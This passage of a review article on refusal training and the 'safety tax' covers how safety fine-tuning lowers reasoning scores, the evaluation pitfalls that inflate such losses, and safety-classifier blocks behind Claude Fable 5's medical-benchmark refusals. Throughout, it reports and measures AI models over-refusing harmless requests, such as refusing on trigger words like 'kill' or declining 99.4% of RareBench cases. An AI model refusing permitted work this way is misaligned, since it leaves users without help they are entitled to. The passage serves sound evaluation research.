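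Xie and colleagues also measured how similar the model's responses to Math-500 problems were to those of the untrained model. As they increased the number of original refusals from 100 to 600, similarity fell and accuracy dropped from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they kept the total at 600 and raised the share of rewritten refusals from none to all, similarity mostly recovered and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that stops solving problems will inevitably write different responses to them. Both series also appear to include the same condition, 600 original refusals, but accuracy was 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other. If so, a single run could be off by more than ten points.

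Lee and colleagues also tested the effect of unfamiliar wording by training two models of similar size on each other's responses. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points after training on data from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, compared with half a point after training on its own responses. Qwen ended at about 42%, below the DeepSeek model's own average of 53.8% on these tests. The DeepSeek model is a weaker reasoner and the data included its answers to harmless prompts, but imitating those answers should not have made Qwen worse than the DeepSeek model itself.

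Unfamiliar text doesn't always cause a loss, though. Lee and colleagues used perplexity to measure how predictable each dataset was to the model before training. A perplexity of 7 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones. For Qwen3-1.7B, the perplexity of its own refusals was 1.55 and that of STAR-1 was 7.35. Yet training on STAR-1 barely changed its reasoning average, which went from 64.9% to 65.0%. STAR-1 has only 1,000 examples, while the DeepSeek responses answered about 40,000 prompts, so the amount of training seems to matter as well as how unfamiliar the text is.

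### Changing the weights in one direction

Another way to prevent the loss is to keep the unfamiliar refusals and restrict how the weights can change. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, did this with the original DirectRefusal data. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a common method for training large models cheaply. It leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and adds a correction:

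W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k. Training changes only A and B. The rank of the correction is r, and α sets its scale. A 5,000 × 5,000 matrix contains 25 million weights, but a rank-1 correction to it has only 10,000 adjustable numbers.

At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. For an input x, the correction adds α(a·x)b to the output, which is the fixed vector b scaled in proportion to how far x points in the direction of a. If a·x is large for harmful requests and close to zero for algebra problems, the correction can push the model towards refusing harmful requests with almost no effect on its algebra. Earlier studies had found that a single direction inside a model can largely control whether it refuses, so Xue and Mirzasoleiman expected such a small correction to be enough.

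Full fine-tuning made three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, safe but lowered their accuracy. Training the original models with a rank-1 correction instead made them about as safe and kept their science, mathematics and programming scores close to where they started. The 14-billion-weight model got slightly worse at programming and the 8-billion-weight model slightly worse on AIME, while the 7-billion-weight model improved slightly. In the largest model, correcting only one type of matrix in 16 of the 48 layers worked nearly as well as correcting it in all of them.

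This is hard to reconcile with a shortage of capacity. If a model with 7 billion weights could not store both refusals and mathematical ability, a correction that added the refusals should have removed some of that ability. Instead, the model easily held both. Full fine-tuning must have made changes that were not necessary for refusals.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman looked for those changes by computing the stable rank of each matrix of weight changes, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. The stable rank estimates how many directions contribute substantially to the change. A matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2, because one direction dominates. After full fine-tuning, most layers of the 14-billion-weight model had stable ranks between 40 and 100, although one direction would have been enough.

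The loss can still come from a conflict in the weights, where some of the changes happened to lie along directions that reasoning depends on, but that conflict was avoidable. Xie and colleagues' results on training data provide some support for this. Training on just ten DirectRefusal examples raised their model's share of safe answers from 38.3% to 89.3%, so most of the other 990 examples trained it to do something it already did.

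#### Why the extra changes do harm

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain the result with a simplified model in which each task is a linear map from inputs to outputs. The old task (reasoning) and the new one (refusing) use separate sets of input directions. The new task's data contains a little random noise in the old task's directions, which doesn't affect the new task's correct outputs. With full fine-tuning, the best way to ignore the noise is to reduce the weights in those directions to zero, which erases the old task.

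A LoRA correction has only r directions to spend. It spends them first on learning the new task, because that reduces the error most. If the new task needs fewer than r, the correction uses the spare ones, Δ in number, to erase the strongest parts of the old task. The resulting error on the old task is at most about

C × Δ / D,

where C is the error of a model that has forgotten the old task entirely and D is the old task's stable rank. With three spare directions and a D of 118.5, the error is at most about 2.5% of C. With a D of 15.5, it could reach 19%. With a D of 1.2, the formula guarantees nothing. Low-rank training should therefore work best when the new skill is simple and the old one is spread across many directions.

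With full fine-tuning, the real models forgot much less than this theory predicts, since training stopped after five passes and a language model's skills don't occupy separate directions. But the theory does predict where LoRA should fail. Following ordinary instructions is presumably a simpler skill than long reasoning, so it should have a lower D and be damaged more by each spare direction. Xue and Mirzasoleiman gave refusal training to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model without long reasoning, and tested it on three sets of short language-understanding questions. This time, LoRA did not offer a good compromise between safety and usefulness.

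The failure fits the theory, but the model's size could also explain it. The model had 1.5 billion weights, while the smallest reasoning model tested had 7 billion, and a shortage of capacity would appear first in the smallest model. Testing an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion weights, or a reasoning model with 1.5 billion, would help to separate the two explanations. Lee and colleagues tested a reasoning model of the smaller size, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, with DirectRefusal and a rank-32 correction, and it lost only 0.9 points. That result favours the theory, although they used different reasoning tests and corrected different matrices.

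Training on enough unfamiliar text can evidently damage reasoning even when the update is low-rank. Lee and colleagues used LoRA throughout, including in the exchange between models that cost Qwen3-1.7B 22.6 points. Xie and colleagues also tried QLoRA, a version of LoRA that needs less memory. With the rewritten refusals, s1.1-7B averaged 59.2% on reasoning and gave safe answers 98.7% of the time, which is better than either method achieved alone in their tests. With the original refusals, the model learned nothing, and several of its scores exactly match its scores before the training. This looks more like a failed run than a real finding, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman did well with the same refusals.

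### How much of the loss is real?

Some of the low scores in these studies probably reflect a token limit rather than poor reasoning. Xie and colleagues allowed each model 5,000 tokens for its thinking and answer together. On MMLU-Pro, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% before any refusal training, half the 57.4% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't think at length. Learning to reason is unlikely to have halved the model's knowledge, so it probably often ran out of tokens before it answered. For comparison, Qwen3.5-9B, a newer reasoning model, used an average of 12,643 thinking tokens per problem in the *Concise-9B* tests.

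The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct show a different fault. It scored 23.7% on GPQA, slightly worse than guessing, and 19.2% on Math-500, although it solved 60.4% of the GSM8K problems. The model answers briefly, so a token limit should not have lowered its scores. The grader probably failed to find or recognise many of its answers.

A tight token limit makes the measured loss smaller than the true loss if refusal training shortens a model's thinking. The limit hurts long thinking most, so it lowers the score before training more than the score after it. Failed answer extraction makes the loss look too large if refusal training changes how a model presents its answers.

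R1-ACT probably caused that problem. In 859 of its 959 examples, the thinking ends with a fixed statement that no further consideration is necessary, and the answer is blank. After training on it, s1.1-7B scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and guessing would earn about 10%. If its answers were at least as accurate as guesses, it gave usable answers to at most about 43% of the questions. Its other responses were blank, cut off, refusals or unreadable to the grader. None of these outcomes shows that the model couldn't have worked out the answer.

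Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment, training s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal for five passes at the same learning rate. Their GPQA results agree closely, with accuracy falling from 58.6% to 35.4% in Huang's study and from 60.1% to 35.4% in Xie's. Their Math-500 results differ widely, with a fall from 91.6% to 48.8% in Huang's study and from 92.6% to 74.4% in Xie's. Huang and colleagues don't state their token limit, so it is unclear whether this difference comes from the scoring or from the training runs.

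Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured accuracy more carefully. They allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens, asked for GPQA answers in a set format, improved the software that extracts those answers, and had a separate model judge the AIME answers. Full fine-tuning still lowered accuracy, while LoRA models scored the same way kept most of theirs. Truncation and extraction errors therefore can't account for the whole loss.

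Refusals can account for some of the lost accuracy, at least in programming. Standard software for programming tests begins each response with a phrase announcing a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed the phrase because it led the fully fine-tuned model to write code when it would otherwise often have refused, and made the original reasoning model skip its thinking. They suspect the phrase is why SafeChain reported that safety training improved some programming scores. Removing it makes the test fairer, but a refusal to write a harmless program now counts as a failure. Neither they nor Huang and colleagues report how much of the lost accuracy came from refusals.

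Later studies with generous token limits found much smaller losses. Lee and colleagues also allowed 32,768 tokens and averaged eight attempts at each question. They trained seven models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights on DirectRefusal. The change in average accuracy ranged from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 1.9, with a mean loss of about 1.5. They used LoRA, so the smaller losses can't be attributed to the token limit alone. After training, Qwen3-4B kept its mathematical ability but refused too often, rejecting 32% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. We would expect this result if training mainly changed how the model responds to requests that sound dangerous.

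*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of gradient projection and reinforcement learning for safety, also tested ordinary SFT on STAR-1. It lowered the average score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on mathematics, programming and knowledge from 65.5% to 61.5%, and lowered the 14-billion-weight version's average from 73.4% to 68.7%. Lee and colleagues found a loss of one point on the same 7-billion-weight model with LoRA, and Xie and colleagues found a loss of 17 points on s1.1-7B. Training on the same 1,000 refusals thus lowered accuracy by one, four or 17 points, depending on the model, the training method and the tests. *SAVeR²* also defines the safety tax as the larger of zero and the drop in accuracy, so a model that improves has a tax of zero. Averaging this tax over many models would make refusal training look more harmful to accuracy than it is, because gains would never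 offset losses.

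## Refusals and formatting marked as wrong answers: Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4

The studies of refusal training do not show how many of the lost points came from refusals of harmless questions. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, by Okonkwo and colleagues, counts refusals separately for Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The researchers gave eight medical and biological tests to Fable 5, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5. They gave each model each question once, without worked examples or extended thinking, and graded the answers against a fixed key.

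MedQA consists of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Fable 5, the newest of the four models tested, scored 79.7%, while the other three scored between 94.3% and 96.0%. The gap of about 15 points came largely from refusals, which counted as wrong answers, rather than from a loss of medical knowledge. Fable 5 refused 222 questions and got 1,015 of the other 1,051 right.

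### Bounds on the missing answers

Suppose Fable 5 would have answered a share q of the refused questions correctly. Its score on the whole test would then be

(1,015 + 222q) / 1,273.

The score ranges from 79.7%, the published raw figure, if q is 0 to 97.2% if q is 1. Leaving out the refused questions gives 1,015/1,051, or 96.6%, which assumes that Fable 5 would have done as well on them as on the rest.

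How much this assumption matters depends on which model Fable 5 is compared with. On MedQA, Fable 5 would need to have got 83% of the refused questions right to equal Opus 4.6, the weakest of the other three models, and 93% to equal GPT-5, the strongest. The table's last column gives the share it would have needed on each test to equal the best other model. PubMedQA asks yes-no-maybe questions about research abstracts, MedXpertQA has specialist exam questions with and without images, and PathVQA asks for short answers about images of tissue. All figures except the counts are percentages.

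| Test | Refused | Score if all refused were wrong | Score on answered questions | Score if all refused were right | Best other model | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 222 of 1,273 | 79.7 | 96.6 | 97.2 | 96.0 | 93 |
| PubMedQA | 200 of 1,000 | 65.0 | 81.3 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 58 |
| MedXpertQA, text | 305 of 2,450 | 57.7 | 66.1 | about 70 | 54.6 | 0 |
| MedXpertQA, images | 32 of 400 | 73.8 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 67.2 | 0 |
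| PathVQA | 71 of 171 | 17.0 | 29.3 | 58.5 | 21.6 | 11 |

Fable 5 led on both versions of MedXpertQA even when every refused question was counted as wrong. It also had the highest score on two sets of radiology questions, where it refused nothing, but its lead over Opus 4.8 was small enough to be due to chance. Its leads on MedQA and PubMedQA depend on how it would have answered the questions it refused.

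### Were the refused questions harder?

Leaving out refused questions is fair only if they were no harder than the rest. Okonkwo and colleagues took the questions Fable 5 refused or answered wrongly and calculated the share that all three other models got right. It was 83.3% on MedQA, 34.6% on PubMedQA and 13.0% on the text version of MedXpertQA.

The MedQA figure is good evidence that the questions Fable 5 refused were about as easy as the rest. All three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions Fable 5 missed. Only 36 of those misses were wrong answers and the other 222 were refusals, so all three models must have correctly answered at least 179 of the refused questions, or 81%. On the whole test, their error counts imply that all three were right on between 85% and 94% of the questions.

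However, 92.3% of the refused MedQA questions came from Step 1 of the exam, which covers basic science, compared with 45.1% of the answered ones. If Fable 5 is weaker at basic science than at clinical questions, 96.6% is too high an estimate of its accuracy on the refused questions. Its accuracy on the roughly 470 Step 1 questions it answered would be a better estimate.

The PubMedQA figure reveals little about the refused questions. Fable 5 missed 350 questions there, 150 of them with wrong answers, and the other models all got the same 121 of the 350 right. Any number of those 121, from none to all, could be refused questions. The low share on MedXpertQA is also hard to interpret, because models share more wrong answers on a harder test, even if the refusals fall at random. The other models' accuracy on the refused questions alone would be more useful, and the researchers could calculate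 it from the answers they already have.

### RareBench: 1,115 refusals in 1,122 cases

In RareBench, a model receives a list of a patient's signs and symptoms and must name the ten most likely diseases. Fable 5 refused 99.4% of the cases, while the other three models refused none. The grader could not read one of Fable 5's seven remaining responses, and four of the other six listed the correct disease first. If Fable 5 had answered every case, its score could have been anywhere from 0.4% to 99.7%, so the result does not measure its ability to diagnose.

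Okonkwo and colleagues tested five explanations for the refusals:

- Signs linked to early death: Fable 5 refused 100% of the cases that listed such signs and 98.6% of those that did not.
- Questions about mechanisms of disease: the refusal rates were 100% for these cases and 99.4% for cases that mainly described a patient's symptoms.
- The length of the symptom list: in a pilot with a reworded prompt, the two cases that Fable 5 now answered had lists about as long as the 23 it still refused.
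- The wording of the prompt: the original told the model that it was a clinical decision support system. Without that sentence, Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of the 1,115 cases.
- The type of disease: the refusal rate was 99.7% in a collection made up largely of severe childhood metabolic disorders, about 85% in two other collections, and 48.8% in a fourth, where the cases it answered were almost all adult autoimmune diseases.

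The researchers consider the type of disease the strongest explanation. They attribute the refusal rates for each type to the original prompt, but those rates correspond to a total of 1,011 refusals in 1,115 cases, exactly the result of the reworded run.

The model refused all but seven cases under the original prompt, so no property of a case could have made much difference to the refusal rate. The explanations based on early death and disease mechanisms failed this test, but that is weak evidence against them. Most of the metabolic cases the researchers reviewed also listed death in infancy or childhood, which makes the effect of disease type difficult to separate from that of severity.

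Fable 5 put the correct disease first in 39.4% of the 104 cases it answered after the rewording. The other models did so in 20.9% to 27.7% of all 1,122 cases. The 104 cases may be easier, so a fair comparison would require scoring the other models on the same cases.

### Blocks from outside the model

Most of Fable 5's 1,945 refusals probably did not come from the model, although Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that its main limitation is its willingness to engage. At least 1,381 of the refusals, including every one on RareBench, arrived with a refusal status code and no text. Another 39, all on MedXpertQA, broke off after some clinical reasoning.

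Both patterns match Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*. Separate AI systems called safety classifiers check requests to Fable 5 and its answers. The response is empty if a classifier blocks the request before any output, and contains only partial text if the classifier intervenes later.

The researchers had doubted this explanation because all 1,945 refusals came back under Fable 5's name, although Anthropic had said in its launch announcement that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer the blocked requests. According to the developer guide, software that connects directly to the model gets this substitution, called a fallback, only if the developer asks for it. Otherwise the refusal comes back labelled as Fable 5's.

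The researchers also pointed out that ordinary exam questions look nothing like the weapons research the classifiers were supposed to stop. But the launch announcement said that most requests related to biology and chemistry would go to Opus 4.8 for the time being. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked". Anthropic accepted many false alarms so that it could release the model for other uses sooner.

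The 222 refusals on MedQA aren't evidence that safety training damaged Fable 5, because a classifier that blocks a question does not change the model's weights. Refusal training can also teach a model to refuse harmless questions, but the empty responses suggest that a filter blocked these. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, which it offers only to approved users, as the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. The most direct test would be to give the refused questions to a version without the biology classifiers.

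None of this rules out an alignment tax in Fable 5. Measuring one would require comparing it with an earlier version of the same model, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 are different models. Nori and colleagues made this kind of comparison for GPT-4 in 2023 and, as Okonkwo and colleagues recount, found that safety tuning had lowered its medical exam scores by three to five points.

#### The user still has no answer

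When Fable 5 refuses a question in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 normally answers instead. On MedQA, this fallback would have recovered most of the lost points, because Opus 4.8 got at least 179 of the refused questions right, which would bring the combined score to at least 93.8%. A developer who had not set up the fallback would have received no answer to about one question in six.

Evaluators disagreed about which of these experiences a score should represent. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports that the testing company Vals AI published Fable 5's results both ways. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which lowered its rank from second to 94th. Neither score measures Fable 5's own ability, because Opus 4.8 supplied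 nearly 38 points of the higher one and the lower one counts every refused question as one that Fable 5 could not answer.

#### Later releases

In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks across its products. If the same reduction applied to exam questions, Fable 5 would refuse about 33 MedQA questions instead of 222, and its raw score would rise to about 94% with no change to the model. However, Anthropic measured this on its products, and the reduction may be different for exam questions.

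Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the safeguards for both Fable 5 and 5.1 fire 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine than the launch safeguards did. Requests related to life-science research still go to an Opus model. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which also covers Fable 5.2, lists no biology update after the one in August and still advises against using Fable models for professional biology research. The refusal counts from July therefore describe the launch safeguards, and the tests would have to be run again to measure how often Fable 5.2 refuses.

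### GPT-4, prime numbers and code fences

Three years earlier, a widely discussed decline in GPT-4 had raised similar questions about scoring. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In their first results, the model's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that worked exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%.

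Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that every number in the first test was prime, so a model would score 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". When they added composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". The model's usual guess had changed, but the first test could not show whether its ability to identify primes had changed.

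Chen and colleagues then revised their test to include equal numbers of primes and composites. Accuracy still fell, from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50%, about what the June version scored. The March version's score is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that it nearly always said "prime". Chen and colleagues partly attribute the drop to the June version being less responsive to instructions to think step by step. If so, people who used that prompt did get less accurate answers, but a different prompt might have recovered some of the loss.

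The programming result had a simpler explanation. The June version often put its programs inside code fences, the rows of backtick marks that tell a chat window to display text as code. The researchers submitted each response unchanged, and Python cannot run code that includes these marks. When a later version of the study removed the extra text, the June model did better than the March one. Requiring a format such as JSON can itself make a model less accurate, but here the program inside the fences was often correct. The change still broke any software that ran GPT-4's responses directly.

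### A deficit that disappeared when models gave only a letter

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found a similar problem in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They fine-tuned open models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. On 300 common-sense questions, they found a deficit of 3.0 points relative to the original model, and it appeared in all 12 fine-tuned versions they tested. This looked like forgetting, but when they repeated the questions and asked for only the letter of the answer, the deficit became a gain of 1.7 points, so they withdrew the claim.

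On 300 questions, these differences amount to nine answers lost and five gained, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The new prompt removed the long reasoning as well as any formatting errors, so the results show that the fine-tuned models could still choose the right answer, but not that they reasoned as well in Greek as before. The method also doesn't suit every test. On logic questions, asking for only a letter lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

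Formatting did not explain every loss in the study. On a larger set of common-sense questions, the released version of Alibaba's Qwen model scored 75.8% and the original scored 82.4%. The released version left out the requested final answer line in 22.9% of its responses, and the original in 0.5%. Counting only responses with that line reduces the gap from 6.6 points to 4.0. This comparison has the same weakness as leaving out refusals, because the two models may have omitted the line on questions of different difficulty.

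OpenAI's Gpt-OSS provides a better test, because Kirouane and Petrocheilos repaired its formatting by training it on a small number of extra examples. On common-sense questions, the share of responses without the answer line fell from 83.5% to 25.7%, but accuracy barely changed, going from 53.7% to 53.3%. The grader searched the rest of the response when the line was missing, so it had probably been giving credit for many of those answers already. Something else must explain the remaining ten-point gap from the original model's 63.2%. In mathematics, the same repair raised accuracy from 74.6% to 78.6%, still well below the original's 90.7%.

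The grader had caused larger errors earlier in the project. It took the last option a response mentioned as the answer, so a model that gave the right answer and then explained why the others were wrong could lose credit. On one test, this gave a fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points. The grader also treated the full stop in Greek numbers as a decimal point, reading 17.500 (seventeen thousand five hundred) as 17.5, but this affected only five of 1,100 mathematics answers.

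### Checks for a before-and-after comparison

Comparing two versions of a model requires the same prompts, the same grader and the same rule for handling blocked requests. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.1 reports a score of 31.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, compared with 17.1% for Fable 5. But Fable 5 received zero for any task that the safeguards interrupted, whereas an Opus model completed such tasks for Fable 5.1. The announcement does not give the number of interrupted tasks, so readers cannot tell how much of the gain came from the change in rule.

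Evaluations need to count refusals and malformed answers separately. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested how consistently 25 models grade other models' work, and sorted their responses into readable verdicts, refusals and malformed output. On a set of medical passages, one Claude model refused about 25% of requests and gave unreadable output for another 22%. A program that combined the two would have reported more than twice the real rate of formatting failures. Companies also use different status codes for refusals, so a program that recognises only one company's code will miss refusals from the others.

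Regrading can often recover a malformed answer, but a refused question has no answer to recover, so the evaluator has to calculate bounds. Suppose a model gets c₀ of n questions right and refuses r₀ before training, and gets c₁ right and refuses r₁ afterwards. The change in its score then lies between

(c₁ − c₀ − r₀)/n and (c₁ + r₁ − c₀)/n.

On a 1,000-question test, a model might go from 800 right answers and 20 refusals to 720 right answers and 120 refusals. Its raw score falls by eight points, but the change in how many questions it could have answered correctly, including those it refused, could be anything from a ten-point loss to a four-point gain. To handle refusals, Bellibatlu and colleagues compare models on the questions that all of them answered, and also report a worst-case figure. Comparing models on shared questions is fairer than scoring each one on its own set of answered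 questions, but it doesn't measure performance on questions that any of them refused.

The test also needs a baseline score for a model that always gives the same answer, which would have immediately exposed the problem with the prime numbers. A second answer format helps show whether a loss depends on presentation, as long as the format leaves room for any reasoning the task requires.

A loss after one training run may not recur in the next. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same model three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the added weights and the order of the examples. The average scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The weakest version left out the requested answer line in 41% of its responses, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so even a formatting problem can come from chance in training. The researchers estimate that reliably detecting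 a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 training runs for each method.

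## Refusals of harmless requests

Most of Claude Fable 5's refusals on medical tests probably came from filters outside the model. Refusal training can also teach a model itself to decline harmless requests. Harmful training examples often share surface features, such as the words "kill", "steal" and "shoot". If nearly every training request that contains "kill" is paired with a refusal, a model can do well in training by refusing whenever the word appears. It may then decline to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program.

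### How often current models do it

Researchers measure false refusals by collecting harmless requests that sound dangerous and counting how many a model declines. XSTest contains 250 of them, including "Where can I shoot a good photo?", and OR-Bench-Hard contains 1,319. Researchers also need a set of harmful requests, because a model that answered everything would have no false refusals.

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran these and other public test sets on six models in August 2026. A response counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both labelled it one. The table gives the percentage of requests refused. FalseReject is a newer set of harmless requests, and StrongREJECT is a set of harmful ones. For Claude Opus 5, the second number is the percentage blocked by Anthropic's separate classifier.

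| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 + 1.2 | 6.2 + 17.4 | 15.7 + 13.0 | 80.8 + 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 94.9 |

XSTest is now too easy to show differences between these models, since 0.4% is a single request. The harder sets still produce many false refusals. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier caused about three-quarters of Opus 5's false refusals, so retraining the model would do little to reduce the total.

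In the system card for Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, Anthropic reports very low rates of false refusal on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Rates can be very different in specialised fields. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless prompts in 91.7% of attempts, though there were only 12 such prompts, each tried five times. Mistral Large 3 refused about one time in 180 across the whole test, which included prompts that were not clearly harmless.

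The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. A common shortcut is to search for stock phrases at the start of a response. Over all 7,664 of Jordan's prompts, this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while the judges put it at 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, the shortcut gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%, because the model tended to refuse conversationally, without the stock phrases.

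### The apology and the reason

A typical refusal in training data combines a statement such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" with a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested which part causes false refusals. Kim and Kim trained base versions of four models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. The requests stayed the same across training runs, but the responses to the harmful ones contained either both parts, only the statement, or only the rationale.

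The table gives the percentage of false refusals on 550 harmless requests from XSTest and a similar set called OKTest.

| Model | Statement and rationale | Statement only | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 54 | 35 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 48 | 45 | 24 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52 | 46 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53 | 58 | 29 |

Removing the statement cut false refusals by 20 to 25 percentage points. These rates are far higher than Jordan's, partly because the models had so little training and partly because Kim and Kim counted evasive or partial answers as refusals.

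Models trained on rationales alone still complied with few harmful requests. On AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests, they complied with 0% to 4%, compared with 1% to 2% for models trained on both parts. On a second set of harmful requests, the rates were 3% to 6% and 0% to 3%, respectively. When GPT-5.1 judged the responses instead, the differences were at most three points and went in both directions. The loss of safety is therefore small, though perhaps not zero.

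Repeated wording is part of the problem. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, false refusals rose by 6 points (Qwen) to 24 points (Mistral), although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Only the responses to harmful requests began this way, so the phrase probably became a signal that a warning should follow. Replacing the usual apology with 15 differently worded ones reduced false refusals in three of the four models, but never to the level of rationales alone.

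Kim and Kim also tested the effect of single words. They trained five versions of each model, adding the refusal statement only where a harmful request contained one chosen word: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". They then asked 50 harmless questions containing each word. When the chosen word was "shoot", for example, Llama's false refusals on the "shoot" questions rose from 12% to 28%. Some of the other changes were as small as three questions. But in all 20 combinations of model and word, the version trained on that word refused at least as many of the harmless questions containing it as any other version did, which is good evidence that a model can learn to refuse requests because they contain a particular word.

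Another test blanked out parts of a prompt one at a time and measured how much each change affected Llama's uncertainty about its first token. After training with refusal statements, risky-sounding words had the most influence in 48 of 79 XSTest prompts. After training on rationales alone, words central to the prompt's meaning had the most influence in 78 of the 79.

Rationales worked better when they named the specific problem. For Llama, specific rationales such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal" led to 25% false refusals, compared with 37% for generic rationales such as "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal". Rationales cut to one sentence, about as long as a refusal statement, kept most or all of their benefit, so length doesn't explain their advantage.

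Kim and Kim report that the kind of response used in training made a negligible difference on six general benchmarks. Llama's average was between 53.3% and 54.1% for all three kinds. Scores on individual benchmarks varied more. Qwen solved 81.9% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems after training on statements alone and 69.2% after training on rationales alone, while Gemma did better with rationales. No kind of response was consistently worse, so these differences may be due to chance in training. The comparison shows that the parts of a refusal have similar effects on ability. It doesn't rule out an effect from refusal training as a whole, because it includes no models trained without safety data.

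### Refusing with damaged reasoning

If refusals depend on surface features, a model should still be able to refuse when it reasons badly. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, tested this by disabling attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. For each head, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the head's output whether an answer to a common-sense question was right. They then zeroed the weights of the 10% of heads in the first 11 layers whose classifiers did best.

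Reasoning accuracy fell from 41.4% to 23.8% in the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2, from 48.7% to 33.4% in the 13-billion-weight version, and from 51.3% to 32.8% in a 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model. The share of safe responses barely changed and stayed above 98% in all three. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models refuse without understanding why a request is harmful.

That goes further than the evidence. The experiment shows that safe responses to openly harmful requests do not depend on those particular heads. But Hu and colleagues contrasted harmful requests with ordinary factual questions, which are easy to tell apart by vocabulary. Recognising that killing a process is harmless may require the heads they disabled, which a test with XSTest could determine. The safety score also came from a model that checks responses for harmful content, so a damaged model that wrote nonsense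 or refused everything would still score as safe. The experiment also gives no evidence about why refusal training lowered the accuracy of reasoning models, because it damaged reasoning and measured the effect on safety.

As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose teaching models to reason about why a request is harmful. They first train on worked explanations, then apply a version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a reward model. Their version scores the reasoning and the final answer separately, and gives more weight to whichever differs more in harmfulness between the two responses. On Llama-3.1-8B, attempts to trick the model into harmful answers succeeded 0.8% of the time, compared with 9.2% after ordinary safety training. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 58.3% instead of 60.5%. These tests don't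 show whether better reasoning about harm also reduces false refusals.

### From refusing to answering in part

In 2023, Meta trained versions of Llama 2 on the same helpfulness data and increasing amounts of safety data. False refusals rose, but average helpfulness held steady. An average over mostly ordinary requests changes little when a model starts refusing a few unusual ones. Kim and Kim later increased their safety data from 256 examples to as many as 2,048, and training on rationales alone produced the fewest false refusals at every size.

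OpenAI changed the goal of the training instead. Refusal training teaches a model to judge the request, usually by its apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this failing. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical-sounding question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but refused when a request for the same details began with "Tell me how to".

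For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to safe completions, in which the model gives as much help as the safety policy allows. The reward for a response is

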